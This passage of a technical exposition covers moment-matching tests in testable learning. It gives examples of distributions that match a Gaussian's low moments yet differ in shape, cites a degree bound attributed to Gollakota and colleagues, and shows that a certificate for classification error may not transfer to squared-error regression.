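Matching a few moments also leaves much of a distribution's shape undetermined. The variable that equals −√3 or √3 with probability 1/6 each, and 0 otherwise, has the same first five moments as a standard Gaussian. A distribution on 25 points can match the first 49 moments and still put about 25% of its probability on 0. To rule out such concentrations, the test must check moments of higher degree. Gollakota and colleagues show that, when the reference distribution is Gaussian, matching moments up to degree Õ(1/ε²) ensures that no projection exceeds the Gaussian probability of any interval by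 more than ε.

The test also requires a specific reference distribution, because the learner must know the moments to compare with. It can check whether the data agree with a standard Gaussian, for instance, but not whether they are subgaussian with some constant. Gollakota and colleagues left open whether a test could work without this knowledge.

A certificate for one loss need not carry over to another. With n = 10,000 and M = 1,000,000, the hidden value changes any classifier's error rate by at most one in a million. But if the variable is the error of a regression predictor, the same hidden value adds a million to the predictor's expected squared error.
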